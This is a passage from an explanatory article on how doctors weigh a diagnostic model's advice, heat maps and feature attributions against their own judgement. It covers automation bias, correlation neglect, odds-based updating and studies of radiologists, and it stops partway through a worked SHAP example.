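# How experts can combine a model's advice and partial explanations with their own judgement in diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions

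## Decision support, explanations and reliance

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis, a risk score or a warning about a drug. Much of the newer software also gives some explanation of how it reached that advice. Suppose an emergency doctor is looking at the chest X-ray of a man with a cough and a fever. She sees a faint haze at the base of the left lung and takes it for an old scar. A model trained on X-rays gives a score of 0.82 for pneumonia. Beside the score is a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the model. Its brightest patch is over the right shoulder, outside the lungs.

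The model may have picked up something irrelevant, such as a metal marker on the plate, in which case the score of 0.82 is weak evidence about the lung. The heat map may not accurately show what the model did, in which case the score could still be sound. Or she may have misread a pneumonia at the left base, whatever the heat map shows. What she should do depends on how much weight her own reading, the score and the heat map each deserve. Pilots with a cockpit warning system face a similar problem, though most of the recent research on experts comes from medicine.

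### Advice and partial explanation

*Advice* is the diagnosis, score or recommendation that the model gives the expert to act on. An *explanation* is an account of why the model produced that output, such as a heat map, a list of the patient's features with their weights, a set of similar past cases, or a paragraph of reasons from a language model. A *partial explanation* covers only some of what produced the output, and nearly every explanation in use is partial in at least one of three ways.

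- It covers some inputs only. A heat map colours the image, but the model may also have used the patient's age and the reason for the scan, and the map leaves these out.
- It approximates the model. A neural network can contain millions of adjustable numbers, so some software fits a short formula that gives nearly the same scores and shows the doctor the formula. Where formula and network part, she is reading reasons for a score that the network did not give.
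- It holds for one case only. A raised white-cell count may have pushed this man's score up, while the same count in a patient on steroids might hardly move it.

*Faithfulness* is how far an explanation reports what determined the output, regardless of whether the output is correct. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, point out that a correct prediction can come with an incorrect explanation, and vice versa. The shoulder patch therefore doesn't show whether the man has pneumonia.

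An explanation may help a doctor judge a model's prediction because no working doctor knows how the model's errors are distributed across all the images it might be given. A bright patch over the shoulder, for example, may be a real hint that the score is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an idealised decision-maker who is perfectly rational, sees the case, the human prediction and the model's prediction, and knows how all of these relate to the truth. An explanation cannot change her choice, because it only reworks the case and the model's output, which she already has.

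### The four outcomes of advice

Once a biopsy or the course of the illness has settled the diagnosis, it is clear whether the advice the expert followed or rejected was right.

| | Expert follows the advice | Expert rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

*Over-reliance* is following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe the outcome of a case. If a doctor always follows a model that is right in 95 of 100 cases, she over-relies on it in the other five, but she has not necessarily reasoned badly in those cases.

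The table leaves out what the expert thought before seeing the advice. If a doctor and the model independently make the same mistake, she is counted as following wrong advice even though it did not influence her. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter count that includes only cases where the first judgement and the advice differ. Over-reliance then means changing a right answer after receiving wrong advice, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer after receiving right advice. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used the looser count and ten that built on the stricter one, so over-reliance rates from different papers are often not comparable.

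One cause of over-reliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking the evidence oneself. *Automation Bias*, an early study of pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it. For example, a doctor may take an unmarked scan to mean that nothing is wrong. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 article, notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. A doctor can also over-rely on a system without automation bias, by checking the evidence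 carefully but still accepting wrong advice because the case is hard.

A score, unlike a yes or no, includes an estimate of how often advice of its kind is right. A model is well *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often the stated thing is true, so that about 80 of every 100 patients it scores at 0.8 have the disease. This helps the doctor decide how readily to follow the model's advice, but not which 20 patients are healthy. Calibration alone also does not make a model useful. In a clinic where 30% of patients are ill, a program that gave every patient a score of 0.3 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the doctor tell ill patients from healthy ones.

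### Higher accuracy with severe over-reliance

Many studies report only how often experts were right with and without the model. The invented figures below show how much that comparison can leave out. In this example, a doctor reads 100 scans, each either diseased or healthy, once alone and once with a model that is right on 90 of them.

| Invented cases | Doctor alone, correct | Doctor with model, correct |
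|---|---|---|
| Advice right (90 cases) | 67 | 85 |
| Advice wrong (10 cases) | 8 | 2 |
| All 100 cases | 75 | 87 |

With the model's advice, the clinician's accuracy rises from 75% to 87%. But when the advice is wrong, she follows it in eight cases out of ten, including six she would have diagnosed correctly by herself. The advice helps more patients than it harms, but the overall gain doesn't benefit the patients who are harmed.

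In a laboratory study from the late 1990s, reported to NASA in *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students monitor gauges and a map in a simple flight simulation. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. Across 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. On the 88 events where the aid was right, students with it averaged 83.03 correct responses and those without it 71.85. The aid failed to announce six events, and its users missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 for the unaided students. On another six events it gave a wrong directive, and its users followed 3.92 of these on average.

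The same pattern occurs in prescribing. In an experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. In *Automation bias* (2011), a review centred on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found that most research showed better overall performance with decision support, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors it introduced, which average performance would not reveal.

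The invented doctor also does worse than the model, which would have scored 90 without her. *Complementarity* means that expert and model do better together than either does alone, which is much harder to achieve than beating the unaided expert. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) explains that when a model is more accurate than people, a person can beat the unaided expert simply by always following the model's recommendation, which leaves it unclear why the person is needed, except for legal and ethical reasons.

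Guo and colleagues show that when a team does better than the human but worse than the model, most of its errors often come from accepting wrong advice, even though the result looks like under-reliance. In the invented example, 8 of the doctor's 13 remaining errors are of this kind. Guo and colleagues propose measuring reliance only where human and model disagree, and separating how often the person sides with the model from how well she chooses when to do so. The doctor and the model disagree on 31 scans, with the model right on 23 and the doctor on 8. If she never abandons an answer that the model shares, she sides with the model on 24 of the 31. A perfect judge would do so only on the 23 where the model is right, and would get 98 of the 100 scans right. The doctor therefore sides with the model almost exactly as often as she should, but she can't reliably tell its good advice from its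 bad, and a general instruction to trust it more or less would not teach her how.

Experts and a model together can do better than either alone, but in experiments so far they have not done so on average. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, many of them outside medicine. People with a model did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. In one set of experiments the paper describes, the interface and the model's accuracy, 73%, were the same across different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and the combination 69%, which was worse than the model alone. In classifying birds, people alone reached 81% and the combination 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues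 suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the model. These results come from older models, and as models overtake experts on more tasks, cases like the bird task, where people alone beat the model, should become rarer.

### From diagnostic programs to language models

Doctors have had computer advice since at least 1971, when a program for diagnosing abdominal pain went into service in Leeds. Massachusetts General Hospital developed DXplain in the 1980s, and it is still running. The doctor enters the patient's findings, and the program ranks the diseases that would account for them. DXplain's knowledge base contains more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 clinical findings, according to *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (2025). Such a program can show its reasons fairly easily because its knowledge base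 records the links between findings and diseases.

Research on how automated advice affects the people who receive it developed largely in aviation. By the 1990s, flight computers planned routes, diagnosed faults and recommended actions, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) already discussed automation bias and countermeasures to it. At the end of that decade, computer-aided detection reached mammography. The software marked anything on a mammogram that resembled a tumour, and the radiologist had to judge each mark and still search the unmarked areas.

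From the mid-2010s, neural networks trained directly on labelled images took over much of this work. Nobody had written down the links between image and diagnosis, so doctors who asked why had no ready answer, and developers added heat maps and other explanations after the fact. Language models have since revived the broad ambition of DXplain. They read a case history in ordinary prose, propose a list of diagnoses, answer follow-up questions and write out reasons on request. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (2026) warns that such output can be fluent and convincing even when the reasoning behind it is incomplete or the case details do not support it.

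### What a vignette study can show

Much of the evidence on reliance comes from *vignette studies*, in which experts judge prepared cases rather than their own patients. The researchers know the right answer, and they can show the same scan with and without advice, or with and without a heat map, and attribute any difference in the experts' judgements to that change. They can also plant wrong advice, which would be unethical with real patients. To study how doctors respond to a model's mistakes on a ward, they would have to wait for the mistakes to happen and then find out about them.

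A drawback of planting the mistakes is that the researcher decides how common they are. If the invented doctor behaves exactly as before, but half the advice is wrong instead of a tenth, she gets about 57 of 100 cases right with the model and about 77 without it. The software that helped her before now looks dangerous. An accuracy figure from a vignette study therefore means little without the share of wrong advice. The rate at which people follow wrong advice carries over better to other settings, but even that may shift, since a doctor who meets several absurd recommendations in an hour is likely to grow suspicious.

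Real work also differs from the test in ways that probably make over-reliance worse. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. A short session with unfamiliar software reproduces little of this. Other differences help the expert. On the ward she can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and over months she may learn where the model tends to fail. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that most had neglected ways of helping people learn, such as telling them whether they had been right. Joint results were better in studies that gave this feedback, though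 the evidence is tentative.

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and seven experiments used a simulated model instead of a working one. Medical studies more often test clinicians, but most assess only the diagnosis. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 121 reported results in favour of combining people with AI. They caution against treating this as a measure of clinical benefit, because most studies measured short-term performance on a task and few followed what happened to patients. Only 11 of the 140 studies focused on how hospitals put the software to use.

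A diagnosis helps or harms patients through its effect on treatment. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of the cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting. Studies that use prepared cases cannot measure this kind of harm because no patient is treated.

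## How to weigh a model's advice against one's own judgement

A doctor who has read a scan and then sees the model's score has two opinions about the same patient. Probability theory gives an exact rule for combining them, but to use it she must know how reliable each opinion is and how much they rely on the same evidence. She can look up the model's accuracy fairly easily, but it is much harder to find out how much of the model's evidence she has already used, and this overlap can change the answer a great deal.

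### Updating in odds form

The rule is simplest in odds. The odds of a disease are the chance that the patient has it divided by the chance that he does not, so a chance of 20% is 0.2 / 0.8, or odds of 0.25. A *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a finding is if the disease is present than if it is absent. Multiplying the two gives the new odds:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

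To turn odds back into a chance, she divides the odds by the odds plus one.

In an invented case, a scan shows a small nodule in a man's lung, and 20% of such nodules in his clinic are cancer. The doctor thinks this one looks suspicious. In the past she has called 60% of cancers and 10% of harmless nodules suspicious, so her reading multiplies the odds of cancer by 6, from 0.25 to 1.5, which is a 60% chance. The model, which flags 80% of cancers and 10% of harmless nodules, also flags this one. If the two readings are independent, the model's flag multiplies the odds by 8, from 1.5 to 12, and the chance of cancer is 92%.

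The doctor's and the model's readings are *independent*, in the sense used here, if knowing her reading would not help anyone guess the model's among patients who have cancer, and the same is true among patients who don't. Their mistakes are then unrelated, though the two will still often agree because both can recognise cancer.

The screen will probably show a percentage instead of a ratio, and percentages are easy to combine wrongly. The model's flag alone raises the chance of cancer from 20% to 67%. Averaging this with her 60% gives about 63%, which is too low if the readings are independent, because two separate signs of cancer should worry her more than either one alone. Converting 60% and 67% to odds, 1.5 and 2, and multiplying them gives 3, or 75%. This is also too low, because each percentage already includes the fact that only 20% of these nodules are cancer, and multiplying counts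 that fact twice. Dividing the 3 by the starting odds of 0.25 corrects this and gives odds of 12, or about 92%.

A score also depends on the patients used to calibrate the model. At a referral hospital where half the nodules are cancer, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 8 produces a score of 89%. In this clinic the same finding implies a 67% chance of cancer, so a doctor who takes the 89% at face value starts from the wrong number when she combines the score with her own judgement.

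### When the doctor and the model use the same evidence

When a doctor and a model read the same scan, their judgements are rarely independent. Suppose both treat a nodule's jagged edge as a sign of cancer. Harmless scars can have jagged edges too, so a scar that misleads the doctor will often mislead the model.

In a hypothetical set of 500 nodules, 100 are cancer. The doctor calls 100 nodules suspicious, and 60 of those are cancer. An independent model flags 48 of these 60 cancers and only 4 of the 40 harmless nodules, so 48 of the 52 nodules that both find suspicious are cancer, the same 92% as before. A model that is equally accurate across all 500 nodules but reacts to the same edge as the doctor might flag 54 of the 60 cancers and 24 of the 40 harmless nodules. Among the nodules she finds suspicious, this model is only 1.5 times as likely to flag a cancer as a harmless nodule (90% against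 60%), so its flag raises the chance of cancer from 60% to just 69%.

| Doctor's reading | Model's reading | Cancer, if readings are independent | Cancer, if both use the same features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Suspicious | 48 of 52 (92%) | 54 of 78 (69%) |
| Suspicious | Not suspicious | 12 of 48 (25%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| Not suspicious | Suspicious | 32 of 68 (47%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Not suspicious | Not suspicious | 8 of 332 (2%) | 14 of 358 (4%) |

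*Information overlap* is the share of the model's evidence that the expert has already taken into account. *Correlation neglect* is treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Here it would lead the doctor to say 92% instead of the correct 69%.

Overlap makes agreement less informative, but in this example it hardly weakens the evidence from disagreement. If the model clears a nodule that worried her, the chance of cancer drops to about a quarter with or without shared features. If it flags a nodule she had passed, the chance is 62% with shared features and 47% without. A model that usually responds to the same features she does has then picked up something she did not, so she has good reason to look at the scan again.

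To find the 1.5, she would need records of nodules whose outcome is known, with her own reading noted before she saw the score. Among the nodules she had called suspicious, she could then count how often the model flagged the cancers and how often it flagged the harmless ones. The developer's accuracy figures cover all nodules, so they give only the 8. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) similarly argues that nobody can measure complementarity until the truth about a set of cases is known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to rely on herself or on the model for the patient in front of her. The combination of doctor and model can also do well on average but worse for some group of patients.

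Without such records, she can at least find out what information the model had. If it used only the scan she has just read, its agreement should raise her confidence less than its accuracy suggests. If it also compared the scan with one from two years ago that she has not opened, she should give its score more weight.

### What advice is worth to someone who already has a view

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, separate what advice could be worth from what an expert makes of it. They start from a *loss*, a number for how badly a decision turned out. The value of a signal S, written v(S), is the loss from the best decision anyone could make without the signal minus the loss from the best decision with it. An expert already has her own information, H, so the model's advice, A, is worth only what it adds:

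v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

We can illustrate the difference with the invented nodules, in the version where the doctor and the model use the same features. The loss is the squared gap between the stated chance of cancer and the truth (1 for cancer, 0 for a harmless nodule), averaged over all 500 nodules.

| Basis of the judgement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Only the fact that 20% are cancer | 0.160 |
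| Doctor alone | 0.120 |
| Model alone | 0.091 |
| Doctor and model, combined correctly | 0.089 |
| Doctor and model, combined as if independent | 0.099 |

The model is worth 0.069 (0.160 − 0.091) to someone with no opinion of their own, but 0.031 (0.120 − 0.089) to the doctor, because she already has much of the same evidence.

She gets the full 0.031 only if she combines the readings correctly. Amin and colleagues prove that, for squared error and some other common losses, the benefit an expert actually gets is:

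benefit = v(A|H) − penalty for misusing the advice

With squared error, the penalty is the average squared gap between the chance the doctor states and the chance she should have stated. Treating the readings as independent adds a penalty of 0.010, which reduces her gain from the advice from 0.031 to 0.021. She still does better than she would alone, but she now does worse than the model would without her. If the penalty were above 0.031, she would do better without the advice.

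Informative advice can make decisions worse through correlation neglect. Someone who reasons perfectly can't do worse with more information, because she can always ignore it. But a doctor with correlation neglect doesn't know that part of the advice repeats what she has already counted, so she has no reason to ignore that part.

A model's advice can also be worth more when combined with an expert's judgement than on its own. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. The doctor and the model use different evidence, and each detects 70% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83.1%, which is high enough to change the decision.

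### Low, middle and high overlap

Amin and colleagues then work out how the balance between benefit and penalty changes with the overlap between the expert's evidence and the model's. They treat the evidence in a field as a large pool of small clues. The expert and the model each average some of these clues to form an estimate. Suppose an expert has averaged ten clues, and the model has used only five of the same ten. She should keep her estimate unchanged. If she treats the model's estimate as new evidence, she counts those five clues twice, along with any errors in them, and her estimate gets worse.

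For an expert with correlation neglect, the expected loss in this model is

1/T + 2λτ/T²

Here λ is the overlap and τ is the *precision* of the model, meaning how tightly its estimates cluster around the truth. T is τ plus the precision of the expert's own estimate plus the precision of what everyone knew beforehand. The first term is the loss the expert would have if the two estimates were independent. The second is the extra loss from the overlap, and it disappears when λ is zero.

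The table applies these formulas to three levels of overlap, assuming the expert's estimate is as precise as the background knowledge. The other figures give the model's precision as a multiple of the expert's.

| Overlap | Expert alone does best | Expert with model does best | Model alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Never | Up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | Up to 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
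| 0.85 | Up to 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When overlap is below a half, even a weak model helps, since most of its evidence is new to the expert. In the middle range, a weak model harms her judgement because counting the shared evidence twice does more harm than the new evidence does good. A better model helps her there, and a very good one is best used alone. Above an upper limit, 0.75 in this example, combining the two is never the best choice. An expert who combined the estimates correctly would benefit from the model at any level of overlap short of complete.

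Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap between the model's evidence and the expert's depends more on the field than on the model's generation. A stronger model draws more clues from the pool available to it, but if it draws them at random, the share the expert already knows stays about the same. An upgrade would therefore make the model more precise without reducing the overlap. Giving the model a new source, such as earlier scans or a different kind of sensor, could reduce it.

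They also conclude that as models improve, the model alone eventually does best in every field. This follows from their assumption that experts keep neglecting the correlation no matter how long they work with the model. The paper is mathematical and contains no data from people. It also assumes that experts give the model as much weight as its accuracy deserves, but radiologists, at least, seem to give it much less.

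### When the expert does not know how good the model is

A doctor with newly installed software may not know how accurate it is for her patients. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines when someone in her position can be sure of gaining from a model's advice. The decision-maker in the paper reasons perfectly and can compare the model's estimates with her own as often as she likes, but she seldom learns the truth. Her only belief about the model's quality is that its estimates follow the truth to at least some minimum degree. She wants to use them in a way that can't leave her worse off on average than ignoring them, and that leaves her better off for every level of quality she considers possible.

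Such a method exists if her errors and the model's are uncorrelated or *negatively correlated*, which means that when her estimate is too high, the model's tends to be too low. She predicts the model's estimate from her own, checks how far the actual estimate is above or below that prediction, and moves her own estimate slightly in the same direction. If the errors are negatively correlated, this direction is sure to be towards the truth on average.

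If the two tend to err in the same direction, she can be sure of a gain only when

shared error < link between model and truth × share of the expert's variation that is error

Covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. The shared error is the largest covariance the expert considers possible between her errors and the model's, and the link is the smallest possible covariance between the model's estimates and the truth. If a fifth of the variation in her estimates is error, the shared error must be less than a fifth of the link for the model to be a safe source of help. If only a tenth is error, the limit is a tenth of the link, so a better expert can tolerate less shared error. An expert who knew exactly how her estimates, the model's estimates and the truth were related would have no such limit and could benefit from any new information in the advice.

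Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between such errors in practice by comparing human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. On a benchmark of questions about future events, with 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments, it was 0.22. They then tried several prompts meant to make the model think differently from people. Only the prompt asking for contrarian reasoning produced a negative correlation, −0.34, and only on the survey experiments. Combining the forecasts cautiously then cut the squared error from 0.0052 to 0.0049.

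These results come from forecasting, and doctors reading scans may share more or fewer errors with a model. The results still suggest that asking a model to disagree is an unreliable way to get independent advice. Amin and colleagues recommend training models to predict what experts miss. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, try something similar with a language model that looks for evidence an existing recommendation has not used. In one task, a vision model estimates the risk of heart trouble from a chest X-ray, and the language model searches the radiologist's written report for findings that would improve that estimate. Training rewards the language model only for findings that add something to the recommendation. The researchers interviewed one cardiologist and one internist about the medical output, which is too few to show that it improves diagnosis.

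### How radiologists weigh advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how far radiologists depart from ideal updating. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, most through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and drew the cases from 324 past patients at Stanford. Every radiologist saw chest X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the model's predictions, and with both. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

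The model, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gave a probability for each finding. The researchers told the radiologists that it used only the image. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and saw 50 examples of its output. In one part of the experiment, 33 radiologists judged the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In another, 35 radiologists judged 50 patients first without the model and then with it. Both parts let the researchers compare the same radiologist's judgement of the same patient with and without the model's advice.

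Most of these findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues had five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital assess every patient. The researchers counted a finding as present if the average probability the five radiologists gave it was above 50%. Accuracy in this study therefore means agreement with a panel of specialists.

On the two findings at the centre of the analysis, the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a finding and one without, the model would score the patient with the finding higher 85% of the time. An ideal combination of a radiologist's reading and the model's would do this 88% of the time, which means the radiologists had some information that the model lacked.

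Seeing the model's predictions did not improve the experts' judgements on average. The average gap between their probabilities and the model's shrank by 18.3%, but their answers came no closer to the panel's. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their distance from the panel by 4.0%. The experts also took about 4% longer with the model.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. Advice helped when the model's score strongly indicated that a finding was absent, but did harm when the score was in the middle of the range. It also improved the judgements of radiologists who had been unsure before seeing it, and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that nothing was there. Radiologists who combined the advice perfectly with their own judgement would not have done worse in any of these groups.

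A mid-range score can mislead because its meaning depends on what the radiologist already thinks. Suppose 20% of patients have a finding and the model gives this patient 40%. Taken alone, the score is a reason to raise one's estimate. But a radiologist who is 70% sure after looking at the same image might have expected a higher score. In that case, she should probably lower her estimate. Agarwal and colleagues found that when the model's score lay between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their probabilities after seeing it, whereas ideal updating would have lowered them.

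To estimate how much weight the radiologists gave each source, the researchers used a version of the odds rule. Taking logarithms turns its multiplication into addition, and each term can then have a weight:

log of final odds = b × log of the model's likelihood ratio + d × log of the radiologist's own odds

For an ideal reasoner, b and d are both 1, and the likelihood ratio allows for what she has already seen, like the 1.5 in the nodule case. The researchers compared this with a version in which radiologists use the ratio for the model on its own, like the 8. That version fitted the answers far better, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. The radiologists behaved as if the model's reading were independent of theirs, but gave it only about a quarter of the weight an independent reading would deserve.

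These two errors can partly cancel, as the invented nodules show. With the estimated weights, a doctor who finds a nodule suspicious and sees the model agree would put the chance of cancer at 71%. If both use the same features, the right answer is 69%. She counts the shared evidence twice, but she discounts the model so heavily that she ends up close to the right answer. When the model disagrees, nothing offsets the discount. If it clears a nodule she finds suspicious, she would say 49%, when the right answer is 27%. If it flags one she had passed, she would say 20%, when the right answer is 62%. The weights come from chest X-rays, not CT scans of nodules, so the exact figures mean little, but they show why it would be poor advice to tell doctors to trust the model more in every case. This would improve her judgement when she and the model disagree but worsen it when both find the nodule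 suspicious.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their account by sorting cases by the effect correlation neglect should have in each. Where it would push radiologists in the right direction without overshooting, the model's advice brought their probabilities 0.095 closer to the panel's verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1. Where it would push them in the wrong direction, the advice moved their probabilities 0.042 further from the verdict. Perfect use of the same advice would have brought them 0.085 closer. Radiologists did lower their estimates when the model was confident that a finding was absent. This does not fit another explanation the researchers considered, that radiologists are afraid to rule anything out, perhaps because of legal liability, and so only ever raise their estimates.

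Some doubts remain. The researchers registered the experiment in advance, but not the analysis of the weights. The panel can be wrong, although the main results held up under several other definitions of the right answer. Offering some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. CheXpert dates from 2019 and works from the image alone. A newer model that also reads the clinical history would be more accurate, but it would use some of the information that only the radiologists had here. Their own readings would then add less, and the ideal combination might hardly improve on the model alone.

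Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes in combining the model's reading with their own, most cases should go either to a radiologist without advice or to the model alone. They also calculate that, if radiologists combined the two readings correctly, it would be best to send many more patients to a radiologist with advice.

### Which radiologists gain from advice

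The weights are averages, and individual radiologists differed considerably. On the two main findings, 48% did better with the model's predictions. A hospital would have trouble identifying these radiologists if it wanted to give the software only to them. Agarwal and colleagues cite a separate analysis of their data which found that neither experience nor accuracy without the model reliably predicted who would gain. Another study they cite found larger gains among people who judged their own accuracy more realistically. This fits the odds rule, since someone who misjudges the strength of her own reading will misjudge how far to adjust it in response to the model, even if she knows exactly how good the model is.

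To find out whether a model helps weak readers most, a hospital has to use one set of scans to identify those readers and a different set to measure how much the model helps them. Suppose it instead picks out the doctors who made the most mistakes on 50 scans and then shows them the same scans with the model's scores. Some of those doctors were merely unlucky the first time, and they would improve on a second reading even if the scores were useless. The model would therefore appear to help weak readers most.

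### Whether pairs beat their better member

The radiologists' results resemble what Vaccaro and colleagues found across many fields, where people working with a model did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Their meta-analysis drew 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, and papers from 2026, including the one by Ferrario and colleagues, still cite it as evidence that such pairs rarely outperform both members.

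MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where the research took place, reported that combinations of people and AI often fell short when the task was to make a decision but showed more promise in creative work. Diagnosis is a decision, so the less encouraging results apply to it. A decision between two answers leaves little room for dividing the work, because when the expert and the model disagree, one of them is right and the expert has to work out which. When she writes a report, by contrast, she can keep the good sentences and rewrite the bad ones.

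People and models working together also did well on tasks where people alone outperformed the model, according to MIT Sloan. When the expert is stronger than the model, the pair can more easily outperform both members because it only has to improve on what she would have done anyway. If the model is stronger, she has to find its mistakes without overruling too many of its correct answers.

The meta-analysis can't show whether pairs do worse on average because people had nothing to add or because they had something to add and used it badly. The radiology experiment distinguishes between these explanations for one group of experts and one model. The radiologists had information that the model lacked, but on average their judgements were no better with its advice than without it.

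## What an explanation shows of a model and what it leaves out

An explanation is supposed to help a doctor tell a model's good advice from its bad advice. Whether it works depends on how the software produces it and whether it looks different when the model is wrong. In *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, Hildt (2025) distinguishes models that a person can follow directly, such as a short decision tree or a scoring formula, from *post hoc* methods, which give an approximate explanation of a model too complex to follow. Heat maps and most feature lists are post hoc.

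### Heat maps

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most widely used methods for making heat maps. The method works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through many layers of small filters. The last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly one pattern, which might be hazy texture or the edge of a rib, appears in each part of the image. The network learns these patterns during training, without anyone choosing them.

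To explain a pneumonia score, the software works out how much the score would rise if a pattern became slightly stronger in each cell of its grid, and averages this over all the cells. The average is the pattern's weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)

Here y is the score for pneumonia before its conversion to a probability, Aₖ(i,j) is the strength of pattern k in cell (i,j), and Z is the number of cells. The software then multiplies each pattern's strength in a cell by its weight, adds up the results, and replaces any negative total with zero:

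heat(i,j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i,j))

Suppose there are only two patterns, with weights of 0.5 and −0.4. In a cell where their strengths are 3 and 2, the heat is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. In a cell where their strengths are 1 and 2, the total is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the doctor sees no colour there. Finally, the software stretches the grid over the scan.

The map leaves out evidence against the diagnosis because negative totals become zero. A clear patch of lung that lowered the score looks the same as a patch that had no effect on it. The map is also coarse, and the original paper describes grids of 14 by 14 cells. It shows where the evidence was but not what it was. A bright patch at the base of the left lung could mean that the network responded to pneumonia, an old scar or the edge of the heart.

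In some networks the map is not even a separate check on the score, because it is the score spread out over the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, explain that when a network averages its final grids and combines the averages with fixed weights, the map's cells add up to the score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, as long as the negative cells are included. A high score for a healthy patient therefore means that some part of the image counted strongly towards the disease, and that part will usually be inside the chest, just as it is for a patient who is ill.

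Other methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. *Occlusion* blurs one small window of the image after another and records how far the score drops. *LIME* hides many combinations of patches and fits a simple formula that predicts the score based on which patches are visible. These methods can highlight different parts of the image than Grad-CAM does for the same prediction.

### Feature attributions

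If a model uses a list of features, such as age and nodule size, software can show how many points each one added to the score. A common method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) set out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The software gives the model the patient's features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

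Let r(S) be the model's output when it knows only the features in a set S. For feature i out of n features, the attribution is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ r(S and i) − r(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is what i adds at that point. With 20 features, each feature's sum covers more than half a million sets of the other 19, so software usually estimates it from a sample.

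An invented model uses two features of a lung nodule. It gives a 10% risk of cancer if the nodule is small and smooth, 30% if it is large but smooth, 20% if it is small but spiky, and 70% if it is both large and spiky. For a large, spiky nodule there are two possible orders. If size comes first, it adds 20 points and the edge then adds 40. If the edge comes first, it adds 10 points and size then adds 50. This agrees with the formula for two features in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021):

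- size: ½ × [(30 − 10) + (70 − 20)] = 35 points
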